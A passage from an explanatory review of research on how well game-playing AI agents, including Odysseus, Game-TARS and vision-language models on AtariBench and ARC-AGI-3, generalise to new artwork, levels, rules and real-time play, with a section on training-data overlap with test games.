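Supervised fine-tuning didn't improve play by itself, but reinforcement learning worked better after it. Pretraining alone was not enough, since even the best model without further training covered less than a quarter of the distance.

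Shi and colleagues then tested Odysseus in three less familiar settings. The first two used 50 new starting positions in the five training levels and 50 in five other levels of the same game. The third used the start of each of the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., which is in colour and has different levels and artwork. For these settings, they report average gains over untrained Qwen instead of distances. They give averages only for Odysseus and show the partly trained versions' results in graphs.

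| Setting | Untrained Qwen | Odysseus |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels, from the start | 270 | 1,512 (459% higher) |
| Training levels, new positions | Baseline | 32.2% higher |
| Five other levels, new positions | Baseline | 41.5% higher |
| Super Mario Bros., 32 levels | Baseline | 23.1% higher |

Some of what Odysseus learned therefore carried over to a game that looks different. In one example from Super Mario Land, untrained Qwen misjudged the distance to an enemy and kept walking into it. In another, it mistook part of the background for a pipe that Mario could enter, and fell into a gap. Better judgement of distances and gaps would help in both games.

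But the gain in Super Mario Bros. is modest. If untrained Qwen covered 12% of a level there, as it did in Super Mario Land, a 23% improvement would take it to about 14%. The gain was also much smaller when runs started from new positions in the training levels, where the artwork was familiar. This may be partly because a run starting midway has less distance left to cover and skips the early obstacles where Qwen got stuck. Odysseus may also have learned the openings of those levels especially well, much as the Amidar agents learned a route.

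The five other levels weren't entirely new to Odysseus either. Its supervised fine-tuning used frames from all ten levels, so it had already trained on images of the test levels paired with written descriptions and suggested buttons. The version without supervised fine-tuning is a cleaner test.

More seriously, Shi and colleagues didn't test a non-pretrained agent on the new levels or on Super Mario Bros. They did train a convolutional network from scratch on one stretch of the first level, where it needed about twice as many samples to play as well as the pretrained agent, even with a hand-picked set of button combinations. Pretraining therefore sped up learning, but the experiment doesn't show that it reduced the generalisation gap.

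### Game-TARS: training on hundreds of games

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes a model trained on far more games. The model controls every game with the same mouse and keyboard actions, so its developers could combine over 20,000 hours of recordings from more than 500 games. In some recordings, players explained their thinking aloud as they played, and the model learned from their words as well as their actions.

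A model that imitates recordings can also learn the shortcut of copying the player's last action, which is correct in more than 90% of steps. To make changes of action count for more, the developers halved the weight with each repetition. When a player holds a key for four steps, the steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

The developers then tested the model, without further training, on games excluded from its training data. It came close to or beat first-time human players in most of the four browser games, and it beat them in a jumping game and a flying game. The comparison used the model's best score from at least five runs and the best score among at least four people, and the browser games paused while the model chose its next action. In ViZDoom, a smaller version of Game-TARS outscored GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps. The developers show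 most of these scores only as graphs.

The evidence that broader training data helps is clearer in Minecraft, although Minecraft itself was in the training data. Adding 200 billion tokens (small pieces of text or image) from other games raised the success rate from 42% to 65%. Adding general images and text, along with recordings of other computer tasks, raised it to 72%.

These gains don't necessarily come from recognising more kinds of character. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and model size in 120 combinations. Early training improved skill with the controls, which helped in many worlds, while later training improved play mainly in the training worlds and similar ones. Game-TARS may therefore do well in a new game partly because it can already steer with a mouse.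 Its Doom test also used unfamiliar maps rather than redrawn monsters.

### A new icon in a maze

The appearance of a character changed on its own in a test by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Frames*. They used a pretrained video generator, which creates a film from a starting image and a text instruction. They fine-tuned it on mazes of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 squares, in which one of 40 icons moves to a goal. To solve a maze, the model generates a film of the icon making the journey. The table shows how often it got the whole path right, with icons from training and with new ones:

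| Maze | Familiar icons | New icons |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 to 6×6, as in training | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| 7×7 | 90% | 92% |
| 8×8 | 80% | 78% |
| 5×5, longer paths | 44% | 36% |
| 6×6, longer paths | 42% | 42% |
| 7×7, longer paths | 40% | 38% |
| 8×8, longer paths | 32% | 32% |

Replacing the icon made almost no difference, apart from a drop of 8 points in one group. Longer paths lowered performance far more. But this is a maze puzzle without enemies, and the icon is the player's own character. The model only has to keep moving the figure it can see in the starting image, not work out whether a figure is dangerous.

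The cause is also unclear, because the model had both pretraining and 40 icons to learn from. Varied icons work much like texture randomisation and might have produced the result without pretraining. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would have had to fine-tune a model on a single icon.

### When a key looks like lava

Pretraining can make an agent depend on what things usually look like instead of on one game's artwork. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) tests this with a reinforcement learning agent. A vision-language model scores frames from the agent's past play, and the scores guide what the agent trains on. The researchers changed only the frames given to the vision-language model and kept the agent's own view and the game's rules the same.

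In one version, keys looked like lava and doors looked like boxes. In another, an abstract, high-contrast pattern covered every object. The agent succeeded almost every time with the original artwork. Both changes slowed its learning and lowered its final success rate, so the scores were more useful when objects looked like what they were.

This weakness differs from that of the Doom agents. A new drawing of a key might cause no trouble if it still looks like a key, but a deliberately odd one could make a pretrained model's guesses worse than none. However, the experiment tests a model that helps with training, not one that plays the game.

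### Specialists still won at Atari

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with PPO agents each trained on a single game. Each player had ten 30-second runs per game. The vision-language models received written rules, some recent frames and notices about points and lost lives, and the game paused while they chose their next actions. The PPO agents still ranked first in 14 of the 16 games compared.

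AtariBench uses only the ordinary versions of Atari games, so the result shows that specialists play better in the version they trained on. It doesn't measure which agents' performance drops more when a game changes. For example, a vision-language model might cope much better than PPO did with a red paddle and ball in Breakout.

AtariBench helps explain why the models played poorly. Fu and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames. At both reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was on the screen, but only 60% to 69% of those about how things were moving. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 91% of the questions about what was on the screen and 73% to 74% of those about motion. A model can therefore recognise a ball but misjudge its motion and move the paddle the wrong way.

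Earlier frames sometimes made models worse at judging position. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as still to the right of the chicken after the car had passed to the left. The researchers reran 28 cases in which models had made mistakes about position. With the full history, 11 of the new answers still contained one, compared with 3 when the models received only the current frame. A model confused by earlier frames may struggle to notice that an enemy has started behaving differently.

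### The newest models

The models on AtariBench date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones are much better at some of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fu and colleagues used to analyse the other models' mistakes, answered 93% of the questions about motion correctly, compared with 74% for the best model that played the games.

The change is larger still on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. Each level's score is the ratio of a good human player's action count to the model's, squared and capped at 100%, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored below 0.4%. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%,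 Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, but up to 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation and used them to plan. The best of these models can therefore work out unfamiliar rules during play, which none of the Atari agents in Blüml and colleagues' tests could do.

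ARC-AGI-3, however, waits for the player's move, while most video games keep running. Luo and colleagues report that on 100 newly generated minigames at their highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra passed 75% when the game paused for it to think, but only 9% in real time. In another comparison, on four game benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 52 to 17.6 when the game kept running, while a small model trained on gameplay fell only from about 34 to 29.5. When an enemy attacks within a fraction of a second, a weaker model that responds quickly can do better than a stronger one that responds too late.

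### Games the model may already know

When researchers test a DQN agent on a new level, they know exactly what it has trained on, but they rarely know this about a vision-language model. Videos and pictures of both Mario games and of the Atari classics are common online, so a model may have trained on the artwork of a supposedly new game, and perhaps on descriptions of its levels.

Researchers may leave a game out of one stage of training but include it in another. Luo and colleagues give the example of SIMA, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent. Its developers tested it on games they had left out of its training on recorded play, but they had fine-tuned its vision networks on images from some of those games.

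Testing agents on new games helps, but developers can still train them on similar ones. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public and scored 30.2% on it, far above earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which the model improved much less. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The puzzles' creator thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

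Some benchmarks, including *Lmgame-Bench*, take steps against such overlap. But a model that has seen a game may still play it badly. Untrained Qwen covered only 12% of the distance in Super Mario Land, and the models on AtariBench fell short of the specialists even when given written rules. Overlap is a greater problem for claims about recognising characters, because a model can learn what a game's enemies look like from pictures alone.

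### Separating looks, rules and enemies

Moving from Super Mario Land to Super Mario Bros. changes the artwork, the levels, the enemies and the way Mario moves at once. An agent that does badly may have failed to recognise an enemy, mistimed a jump or misunderstood a rule, while one that does well may have succeeded only because the two games are similar enough. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether a model can recognise things in a new style, control a new game and reason about new rules. Tests that change one visual feature at a time, like those in KAGE-Bench, would show whether the model can recognise things in a new style, but the main tests of Odysseus and Game-TARS don't do this.

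None of these tests changes only the enemies' behaviour. An enemy in a new game may move differently, but it also looks different and appears in a different level. The tests therefore don't show whether Odysseus would still jump at the right time if a familiar enemy in a familiar level stopped, turned round or charged. Odysseus receives one frame at a time, so it can't directly see how fast an enemy is moving.

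HackAtari already includes variations that would allow a more direct comparison, such as the red paddle in Breakout, the lazy enemy in Pong and the stopped cars in Freeway. Researchers could test vision-language models and PPO agents on the same original and modified games, pausing the games while the slower models choose their actions.
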